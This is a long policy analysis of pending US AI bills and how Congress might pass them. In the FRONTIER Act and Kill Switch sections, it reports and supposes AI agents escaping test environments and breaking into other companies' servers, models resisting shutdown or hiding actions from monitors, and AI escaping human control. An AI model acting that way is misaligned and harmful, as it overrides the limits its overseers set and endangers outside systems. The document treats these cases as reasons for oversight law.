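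These powers would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, an unusual limit on the executive branch. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export control directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials acting on the same concern would probably have had to make written findings, give Anthropic a hearing and tell Congress within three days. Companies that fear arbitrary treatment by this administration could find this limit attractive.

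#### The effect on state laws

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption from all regulation of model development to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights law against those who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. But Obernolte and Trahan also removed the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, presents the clause as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

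The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "enforce" suggests that existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would lose their force, but those states could argue that their laws survive because the obligations in them are not "new". Courts would have to settle the question unless the sponsors redraft the clause. Trahan, who co-wrote the clause, now praises the state laws it could displace as a blueprint for building public trust.

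#### Trahan's planned update

On 1 December, Trahan announced three main changes. Independent evaluators would get "embedded access" to the largest AI laboratories. Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. The government could order specific corrective actions or pause a model when a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". Trahan also wants the bill to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

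The new pause power is the biggest change because it has a lower threshold. Under the introduced bill, the Secretary can act only if a catastrophic risk is imminent. Under the update, poor risk management would be enough, even if no catastrophe seemed imminent. The announcement leaves open who would issue these orders, how long a pause could last and how a company could appeal. It is also unclear whether Obernolte and the other Republicans will support the changes. Trahan wrote that strong safety and transparency requirements once felt like the best Democrats could hope for in a Republican Congress and are now "table stakes".

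### A safety incident under the two versions

Suppose a developer has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development over the past three years, which puts it in the top tier. During an internal test, its agents break out of the test environment and enter another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. No one is hurt, and engineers stop the agents the same day.

Under the introduced bill, assuming that it is fully in force, the incident would probably unfold like this:

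1. Day 0. Staff learn enough to believe that they lost control of the model. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm.
2. By day 3. The company sends the Commerce Department a confidential report. State attorneys general who have opted in also receive it. If the incident had threatened imminent death or serious injury, the company would have had to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.
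3. Day 5. The company's licensed evaluator concludes that its last favourable assessment no longer holds. It has seven days to send a supplemental report to Commerce and the company, so the report arrives by day 12.
4. By day 19. The company tells the evaluator in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
5. By day 26. The evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
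6. By day 33. The company sends its response and the evaluator's opinion to Commerce.

Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any point. If the company filed its first report ten days late, the fine could reach $10 million, or 0.05% of its three-year revenue. The company would probably worry more about the publicity and the attention of state attorneys general than about the fine.

The bill's weakness is that it may not force the company to do more if it promises too little on day 19. The bill plainly requires the company to respond to the evaluator's recommendations, but not to carry them out. Commerce has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and a reluctant department could write lenient ones. The Secretary could suspend the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show after an intrusion that hurt no one, unless the evaluator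 found that the same model could soon do something much worse. The evaluator would then have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

Under Trahan's update, evaluators with embedded access might learn of the escape directly on day 0, without waiting for the company's account. If the company's fixes were inadequate, the government could order a specific fix, such as cutting the agents' internet connection during tests, or pause the model until the company made that fix. The government would not have to predict an imminent catastrophe to do either.

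The update would also cover near misses, such as a case in which the agents found a way out and tried to use it, but failed because an engineer happened to have unplugged a cable. Under the introduced bill, the company could argue that it never lost control and had nothing to report. Under the update, it would have to tell the Commerce Department, and other developers might be able to check for the same flaw. The drafters will have to define a near miss carefully, because companies test models by trying to make them misbehave and could otherwise flood the department with routine results.

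The bill's requirements would take effect in stages after Trump signed it. If it became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until late December to write its main rules. The published frameworks and yearly audits would come in mid-2028. The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year of Commerce licensing the first available one. If Commerce did so in late January 2028, the deadline would fall in late January 2029, just after Trump leaves office.

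### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than either version of the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and neither party's leadership has adopted it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

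No person or company could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The summary contains nothing on state AI laws.

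Some people who build advanced AI support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed it because he believes superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Sanders told Cappelletti, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" The sponsors want to stop anyone from building a superintelligent system because penalties would be of little use if one escaped human control.

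The definition is the bill's weakest point. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues in its subheading that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong because "a broad range" is much less than "all", and "match or exceed" sets the bar at human level. A prosecutor could plausibly apply that wording to the leading models of late 2026. The sponsors could meet the objection by covering only AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field, or by concentrating on the second definition, which is closer to the danger they describe.

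The original bill has little prospect of becoming law under Trump, but it shows what many progressives want and is a source of narrower proposals. In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Trahan's update addresses the same risk, so this is one provision that supporters of both approaches could agree on.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

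Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, the Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would write the rules and update the definitions every year. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, much longer than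 under the FRONTIER Act.

The Secretary could respond to a serious incident with a proportionate order, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. An incident qualifies if, for example, a model resists a shutdown command, hides its actions from monitors or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. Fines would run up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

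The case for the bill rests largely on what happened to Anthropic in June. Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that the government had to improvise with export controls, a trade instrument, because it had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". Graduated powers look better suited to this purpose. They could also reduce the damage from overreaction, because officials could restrict one dangerous capability while hospitals and businesses kept using the rest of a system.

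A company can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or a thief copies them, it cannot shut down the copies that others run. The bill also excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, so the company could argue that the bill does not cover the best-known incident of 2026. The government could reply that the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test, but the sponsors would do better to clarify the exclusion.

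The bill contains no clause that displaces state AI laws. It conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, whose limit on other federal powers could block some of Homeland Security's orders if Congress passed both unchanged. The House brought neither bill to a floor vote in 2026, and the Senate blocked Senator Kennedy's similar bill.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had no cosponsors in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). Democrats could adopt it in 2027 as a modest measure that a Republican first proposed.

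The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary decide which models and developers to cover, with 180 days to identify those that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report incidents and some capabilities within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million a day for violations. A company would have to notify Commerce if it found that a model could materially help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could speed up AI research unprompted in ways that might have serious security implications. In this respect, the bill requires more information than the FRONTIER Act's incident rules do.

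It also covers near misses, defined as serious harms that a developer avoided through luck rather than its own safeguards. Trahan could borrow this definition, which would exclude most routine tests and be harder for Republicans to attack because one of their own members wrote it.

The bill would also require the Secretary to notify the leaders of both chambers and the chairs of several committees within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing serious risk. In 2027 most of those people will be Democrats.

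The bill gives developers legal protection in return for reporting. No one could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and federal and state officials could not use the information to regulate the company or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on the information to prevent harm. These protections should make companies more candid, but they could hinder a state that learned of reckless conduct from a report and then had to prove it with other evidence. The bill does not otherwise displace state AI laws.

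### Liability for harm

Trahan says one question voters want Congress to answer is who is responsible if an AI agent acts on its own and hurts someone. Her FRONTIER Act, as introduced, does not settle this. It gives injured people no new right to sue developers, though they could probably still bring ordinary negligence claims because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws. It also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

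Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would go further by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Courts could award damages, and states could keep stronger protections. Durbin leaves the Senate in January, so another Democrat would have to take over the bill.

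Liability gives federal agencies little new power, which makes it useful when Democrats distrust the people running those agencies. Private plaintiffs can sue without the Commerce Secretary's help, including over harms well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties. But a court case can take years, and it may be very hard to prove which design choice led an AI agent to act as it did. The threat of damages is also a much weaker deterrent when a catastrophe would cause more damage than the company is worth, because plaintiffs can't collect more than the company has.

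### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) previewed it on 3 September, and the sponsors announced its introduction on 9 September. The bill mainly concerns organisations that use AI agents, many of which do not know how many agents are running on their networks or who built them.

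Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would publish guidance on keeping an inventory of AI agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The standards would be guidance for other businesses. The announcement doesn't mention penalties or state laws.

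The bill would do less than its name suggests. An inventory would help a company find an unauthorised agent on its own network, but it would not stop a frontier developer from losing control of a model. Still, federal purchasing can influence a whole market, because suppliers often prefer to sell one product to all their customers. Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet services, support the bill. They could gain business from the standards, so their support is weak evidence that the bill would work, but it does suggest that at least this part of the industry will not lobby against it.

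### Electricity costs from data centres

Data centres can raise household electricity bills when a utility builds power plants and lines to serve them and spreads the cost across all its customers. The simplest remedy is to make data centres pay the full cost of the capacity they need. But state commissions set most retail electricity prices, while the federal government regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. A federal bill would therefore have to use those federal powers, put conditions on federal support or override the states.

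Democrats agree more on the goal than on the method. Sanders has the toughest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate draft from March that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to a summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), those laws would have to prevent new or upgraded AI data centres from increasing consumers' utility bills or harming the environment, let local people approve or reject them, require builders to use union labour, and rule out taxpayer subsidies. The Energy Department would collect and publish data.

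A moratorium on data centres would protect consumers, but it would also slow AI, because developers need data centres to train and run larger models. It would do this without giving an official power over any particular model. It would also stop data centres that paid for their own power plants, as well as those that shifted costs to their neighbours. A law that only made data centres cover their costs would address electricity bills more directly and would probably attract more Republicans.

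### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats disagree about how far to go and how much Republican support they need. Trahan, Lieu, Gottheimer and Subramanyam have backed bipartisan bills, which keep AI development legal and add reports, audits, standards or emergency powers. They are not all centrists. Lieu calls himself a progressive and wrote the Kill Switch Act with a conservative Texan.

Even these members have disagreed over state law. Gottheimer co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, which opposed the June draft. Peters supported the draft and said in a statement on Capitol Releases that he wanted a starting point from which to "develop a better bill". He credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. The July bill's narrower preemption is some evidence that he was right, although making the preemption permanent gave critics a new objection. Democrats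 are likely to divide again over whether to trade preemption for safety rules in any negotiation with Trump.

Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligent AI because they think better reporting is not enough if developers are building something that could escape human control. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described them as leading progressives "drawing a line in the sand". Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but its members do not necessarily all agree with him. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the ban would attract. It also noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centres, so that position has some appeal on the right.

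Progressives can also cite recent votes. Voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres in November and chose limits in all but one case, according to Trahan. These results are good evidence of resistance to local construction. They are weaker evidence of support for a national moratorium, and very weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, since a person can object to a data centre next door while using AI at work.

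Moderates such as Peters think the AI debate has become too populist. They worry that anger at technology companies will produce rules that sound tough but either do little for safety or damage a valuable industry. The complaint is partly fair, because the moratorium would treat well-run and badly run projects alike. But moderates can take it too far, since public anger is also a large part of why Congress is considering safety rules at all, and Peters himself sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

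Progressives and moderates each have some leverage in the House. With 260 seats, Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republican votes. The Progressive Caucus has had close to 100 members in recent years, so a united caucus could defeat a party-line bill it considered too weak. A smaller bloc of moderates could defeat one it considered too harsh. Republican support would allow Democratic leaders to lose more votes from their own party, which is another reason to expect the leaders to begin with something close to the FRONTIER Act and offer progressives separate votes on data centres or recursive self-improvement.

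## Getting a bill through the House and the Senate

Democrats can try to get AI rules to Trump's desk in three ways: pass a stand-alone bill, attach the rules to a must-pass bill, or use budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that senators cannot filibuster. They should be able to get any of these through the House, so the choice depends mostly on the Senate.

| Route | Republican senators needed if all 56 Democrats agree | AI rules it can carry | Timing |
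|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone bill | 4 | Any | Any time from January 2027 |
| Must-pass bill | 4, for the package as a whole | Any that the negotiators accept | Probably early 2027, September and December |
| Reconciliation | None | Taxes, fees and spending, but almost no safety duties | After both chambers agree on a budget resolution |

### Committees and the House vote

A new FRONTIER Act will probably go to the same two House committees as the old one, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking to chair the Science Committee, according to Claims Journal. Frank Pallone of New Jersey would chair Energy and Commerce if House Democrats follow seniority, as they usually do. They vote on their chairs, however, so neither post is guaranteed.

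In the Senate, a frontier AI bill would most likely go to the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its top Democrat, is the likely chair. She helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, so she may well resist the FRONTIER Act's permanent preemption clause.

The wording of a bill affects which committees get it. A liability bill would normally go to the Judiciary committees, and a bill that gives shutdown powers to the Homeland Security Secretary could go to the homeland security committees. Each extra committee is another place where a bill can stall. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Such a committee could consider AI issues together, but select committees often lack the power to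 send bills to the floor. Without that power, it could hold good hearings but would leave the legislative work to the chairs of the existing committees.

Once a bill leaves committee, Democratic leaders can pass it with 218 votes. They could also bring it up under "suspension of the rules", a faster procedure that allows no floor amendments. That requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if all 435 members vote, so Democrats would need 28 to 30 Republicans. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way in April 2025, by 409 to 2. A similar vote on a frontier AI bill would be the best early sign that the House could override a veto, since an override also requires two-thirds.

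### How cloture works

A determined minority in the Senate can force the majority leader to win two rounds of cloture on one bill:

1. The leader moves to take up the bill. Senators can normally debate this motion at length, so they can filibuster a bill before the Senate has even started on it.
2. At least 16 senators sign a cloture motion to end the debate.
3. The Senate votes on cloture two days later. It takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 if no seat is vacant. An absent senator therefore has the same effect as a no vote.
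4. If cloture succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours. A simple majority then takes up the bill.
5. Senators can now debate and amend the bill itself, so the leader repeats steps 2 to 4. After cloture, amendments have to be relevant to the text.
6. A simple majority passes the bill.

Suppose a bill has 60 votes throughout, Schumer files the first cloture motion on Monday 1 March 2027, and opponents use all their time. The Senate votes on cloture on Wednesday and takes up the bill on Thursday evening. Schumer files a second cloture motion that night, the Senate votes on it on Monday 8 March, and the bill passes on the evening of Tuesday 9 March. The process takes nine days, and a separate cloture vote on a major amendment would make it longer.

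Few bills are worth that much floor time. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Schumer's plan for the first 100 days includes health care and tariffs. He has also named the effect of data centres on consumers' energy costs as a priority, which may make bills on electricity costs more likely to get floor time than bills on frontier safety.

### Finding four Republican senators

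With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans for cloture. They would have needed five with 55 seats, the figure in some early counts.

Every Democrat who votes no or stays away raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If two Democrats opposed a bill because it preempted state laws and a third opposed it as too hard on the industry, its sponsors would need seven Republicans. The Columbia political scientist Gregory Wawro cautions that not everyone with a "D" next to their name will "vote in lockstep" (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*).

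Several Republican senators have sponsored AI rules:

- Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote the AI LEAD Act with Durbin. He also has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."
- John Kennedy of Louisiana wrote the AI Emergency Button Act.
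- Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a bill in 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.
- Katie Britt of Alabama co-sponsored a 2025 bill to restrict AI companion chatbots for children.

These four senators would not necessarily all vote for the FRONTIER Act. Hawley looks like the safest vote because he is the only one with a record of supporting federal evaluation of advanced models. A senator can want to protect whistleblowers or children and still oppose letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Kennedy's bill gives companies control of the shutdown switch, so even his support for a government shutdown power is doubtful.

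Recorded votes are weak evidence of whether Republicans would support federal AI regulation. All but one of the Republican senators voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but senators who voted to let states regulate AI may still oppose federal rules. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act without opposition, which shows that Republicans will support rules against a specific and widely understood harm.

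In the outgoing House, Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin, Moran and Lawler sponsored or cosponsored bills on frontier models or AI agents. Russell Fry of South Carolina and Subramanyam are founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus wants to start work on a federal framework. House members don't vote on cloture, but a House vote with real Republican support would make it easier for a Republican senator to support the bill.

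Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that four Republican votes should be easier to find than ever. The party's defeat gives Republicans a reason to break with Trump. The industry's political committees also did badly, while committees that support AI safety did well. Leading the Future, an industry committee, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. These results should make Republicans less afraid that voting for AI rules will bring many attack ads.

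However, some of the Republicans most likely to need distance from Trump have just lost their seats. Those who remain mostly represent safer states, where they may worry more about a primary challenge than a general election. In September, Kennedy told Fox News, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," in a report carried by WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The loss of nine seats in the election since then may have changed some minds, but no Republican senator has yet confirmed that with a public commitment.

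A serious AI incident could change more minds. Solender points out that recent bipartisan laws, such as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022, have often followed crises. Without a crisis, Democrats seem able to get four Republicans to support a bill on incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, but it will be much harder to get them to support one that lets the government pause a model over poor risk management.

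### How Rand Paul blocked the AI Emergency Button Act

On Wednesday 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his bill, a request that any senator can block. He chose this fast-track route because Congress was about to leave for the election. He had told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought his shutdown requirement was the only idea that could pass soon.

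Kennedy said the bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would operate the switch, not the government. He warned that a model able to improve itself could, in the worst case, escape human control.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The next day Paul told reporters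 that imposing rules on a whole industry in one day of floor business would be "crazy", according to WFMD.

Paul had a point about the procedure, since unanimous consent works well for uncontroversial bills and a new duty on a large industry deserves a markup. His example about doctors is easier to answer, because a bill can leave out ordinary medical software by setting a threshold for computing power and revenue, as Lieu and Moran's does.

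Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, has made a different objection to kill switches in general. Giella reports that he wants mandatory monitoring and thinks AI has not reached the point of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. Monitoring complements a kill switch, though, because a company has to notice dangerous behaviour before it can stop it.

The episode shows that one senator can block a fast-track request, but not how many senators oppose the bill, since the Senate never held a roll-call vote. In 2027 Schumer could schedule the bill under the ordinary procedure and find out whether it has 60 votes.

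### Whether the 60-vote rule will last

The rule still stands and will probably survive this Congress. Senators could weaken or abolish it with the "nuclear option", in which a simple majority sets a new precedent for how the Senate interprets its rules. Vice President Vance would break a tie against the Democrats, so they would need 51 of their 56 senators.

Democrats disagree about whether to change the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland calls it anti-democratic and wants to abolish it, but he lost the leadership election to Schumer on 1 December. Even Van Hollen told colleagues that they should first try to win over four Republicans, then discuss how much obstruction would justify a change. Andy Kim of New Jersey warned that a change could be "a double-edged sword", while Ed Markey of Massachusetts wants the filibuster discussed. New moderates such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and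 James Talarico of Texas could decide the matter.

Schumer has not committed to abolishing the filibuster. In 2022 he forced a vote to weaken it for voting rights legislation, which failed when two Democrats sided with the Republicans. Asked about abolishing it after his re-election as leader, he deflected the question (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

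Republicans are divided too. Trump spent much of 2026 urging them to end the filibuster to pass his elections bill, the SAVE America Act. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader, said repeatedly that he lacked the votes to end it. Republicans now have a stronger reason to keep the filibuster, because it will be their main protection in the minority.

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, proposed a smaller change in October. They would keep the general 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority, and would cut the time after cloture from 30 hours to 12. This could help an AI bill considerably if a few Republican sponsors were enough to make it bipartisan. The package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want to hold the vote before Daines leaves in January. Even if all 47 current Democrats supported it, 20 Republicans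 would have to join them.

Ending the filibuster would make only a limited difference to AI legislation. A bill that Trump is willing to sign will probably win the votes of four Republican senators anyway, and a bill that cannot attract four is far short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto. The 60-vote rule would matter most for a bill that Trump disliked but would not veto. Mesa expects Democrats to wait until after the 2028 election to decide whether to end the filibuster, which makes sense while Trump can veto what they pass.

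### Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill

A president has to sign or veto a bill as a whole. In 1996 Congress gave Bill Clinton the power to cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. Trump could veto a stand-alone FRONTIER Act without losing anything he wants. If Democrats attached the same text to the defence bill, a veto would also reject a year of military policy. If they attached it to a funding bill near a deadline, a veto would close parts of the government.

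This makes a veto politically harder, but Trump could still issue one. He vetoed the defence bill in 2020, partly because it did not include a change he wanted to internet law. Funding has already lapsed twice in 2026, so neither party rules out a shutdown. A standoff would hurt Democrats too, since they want the government open and would have to explain why AI rules were worth delaying military legislation. They would be in a stronger position with a small and popular measure, such as incident reporting, than with a power to pause models.

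Democrats could try attaching an AI measure to a defence or funding bill, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters. The package would normally still need 60 Senate votes to end debate, but a Republican who would filibuster the AI measure alone may be unwilling to block the whole package. A measure with 57 or 58 votes on its own could become law this way.

The annual defence bill is a better place for permanent rules than a funding bill. It already covers the Pentagon's use of AI, and Congress often adds unrelated measures to it. Both chambers have rules against writing new policy into funding bills, although leaders can get around those rules. The easiest AI measure to put in a funding bill is a ban on spending, such as forbidding the Justice Department to use its budget to sue states over AI laws. Such a ban normally lasts only as long as the funding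 does.

#### The calendar for 2027

Government funding runs out on Friday 11 December 2026. Lawmakers expect a stopgap to extend it temporarily at existing levels into February or March. The White House has suggested 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress passes the stopgap, the funding bill needed when it expires will be the new majority's first must-pass bill.

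The defence bill will take longer. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) dates the committee's approval of the last one to early June. The full House passed it in July by only 216 to 212, as Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported. In mid-October the Senate version had still got no further than committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A similar pace would produce this calendar for 2027:

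| Time | Bill | Opportunity for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| February or March | Funding for the rest of fiscal 2027 | Early, with little time to negotiate a complicated text |
| May to July | Fiscal 2028 defence bill in committee and on the House floor | Members can add AI rules as amendments |
| 30 September | Funding deadline for fiscal 2028 | Probably another stopgap, which leaders usually keep simple |
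| December | Final defence bill, and perhaps full-year funding | The most likely time for a large deal |

The FRONTIER Act seems most likely to pass in December. The House could pass it as a stand-alone bill in the spring, senators could negotiate changes over the summer, and Democrats could add the agreed text to the defence bill in the autumn. Sponsors who wait until November to draft the text will have much less chance of passing it.

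Large packages can also fail because they contain too many disputed measures. On 7 December 2026, Senate leaders were trying to combine funding with the defence bill, a farm bill and possibly health care and surveillance measures. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that House Republican leaders preferred a funding bill on its own, and that the conservative House Freedom Caucus called the Senate plan "a mess". Thune argued that the Senate had no time to pass the measures separately. AI rules would face the same problem in December 2027, because each measure added to a package brings in opponents as well as supporters.

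#### How opponents remove a rider

A rider is a measure attached to a bill on another subject. Its opponents have several chances to remove it:

- Leaders can keep it out at the start. In the House, the Rules Committee can refuse to allow the amendment.
- A member can argue that the amendment breaks the chamber's rules, for example because it is unrelated to the bill. The House Rules Committee can waive that objection in advance.
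- Any member who gets a vote on an amendment to strike the rider can remove it with a simple majority.
- Negotiators can drop it when they combine the House and Senate versions. On the defence bill, they usually consult the committees that handle the subject and avoid measures those committees oppose.

An AI rider is probably most at risk during negotiations between the House and Senate. These take place largely in private, and members then vote on the final package with no realistic chance to change it. Negotiators can therefore drop a rider that passed the House easily without anyone voting against it. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, which should help, but they will still need a package that at least four Republican senators accept.

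### The Republican attempts to preempt state AI laws

Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House in 2025, but their attempts to pass AI provisions through reconciliation and the defence bill both failed.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Republicans used reconciliation, so they did not need Democratic votes. Senators then spent weeks trying to save the provision. They renamed it a "temporary pause", added exceptions, cut it to five years and made it a condition for new federal broadband money, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a collection of commentary from the legal research institute LawAI. The link to broadband money helped the provision comply with reconciliation rules, but it also gave states a new reason to object.

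Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise on the pause, then abandoned it and offered an amendment with Cantwell to remove the pause altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin was so wide partly because the pause was already lost, and senators had no reason to defend it.

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws, using the defence bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language. They had not published a text by 20 November, when the bill was already near its final stage. LawAI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and the final bill left preemption out. Trump instead signed his executive order against state AI laws that December.

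The next proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, took the ordinary legislative route and combined federal safety duties with a three-year limit on state laws. One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it had a Democratic co-author, which the 2025 attempts lacked. LawAI had predicted that Republicans would have to offer some real federal policy in exchange for Democratic votes, because outside reconciliation they needed seven Democratic senators to reach 60.

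The December 2026 session gave Republicans a last opportunity to pass preemption before they lost control. Rosenberg's 7 December list of additions to the year-end package did not include preemption. However, the list was incomplete and negotiations were still open, so a late attempt remained possible.

This record should worry Democrats who hope to add AI rules to a large bill. Republicans had the majority, the president's support and two suitable bills, but their own members disagreed on the policy. A safety rider may do better because any limits it put on state power would come with federal rules. If it includes permanent preemption, though, it could unite some of the same opponents.

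### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, in which both chambers tell certain committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The president does not sign the resolution. The committees then write the bill, and the Senate limits debate on it to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster it. Democrats could pass it with 51 votes, even if up to five of their own senators voted against it.

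The Byrd rule greatly limits what Democrats could include in a reconciliation bill. It allows any senator to object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end a filibuster.

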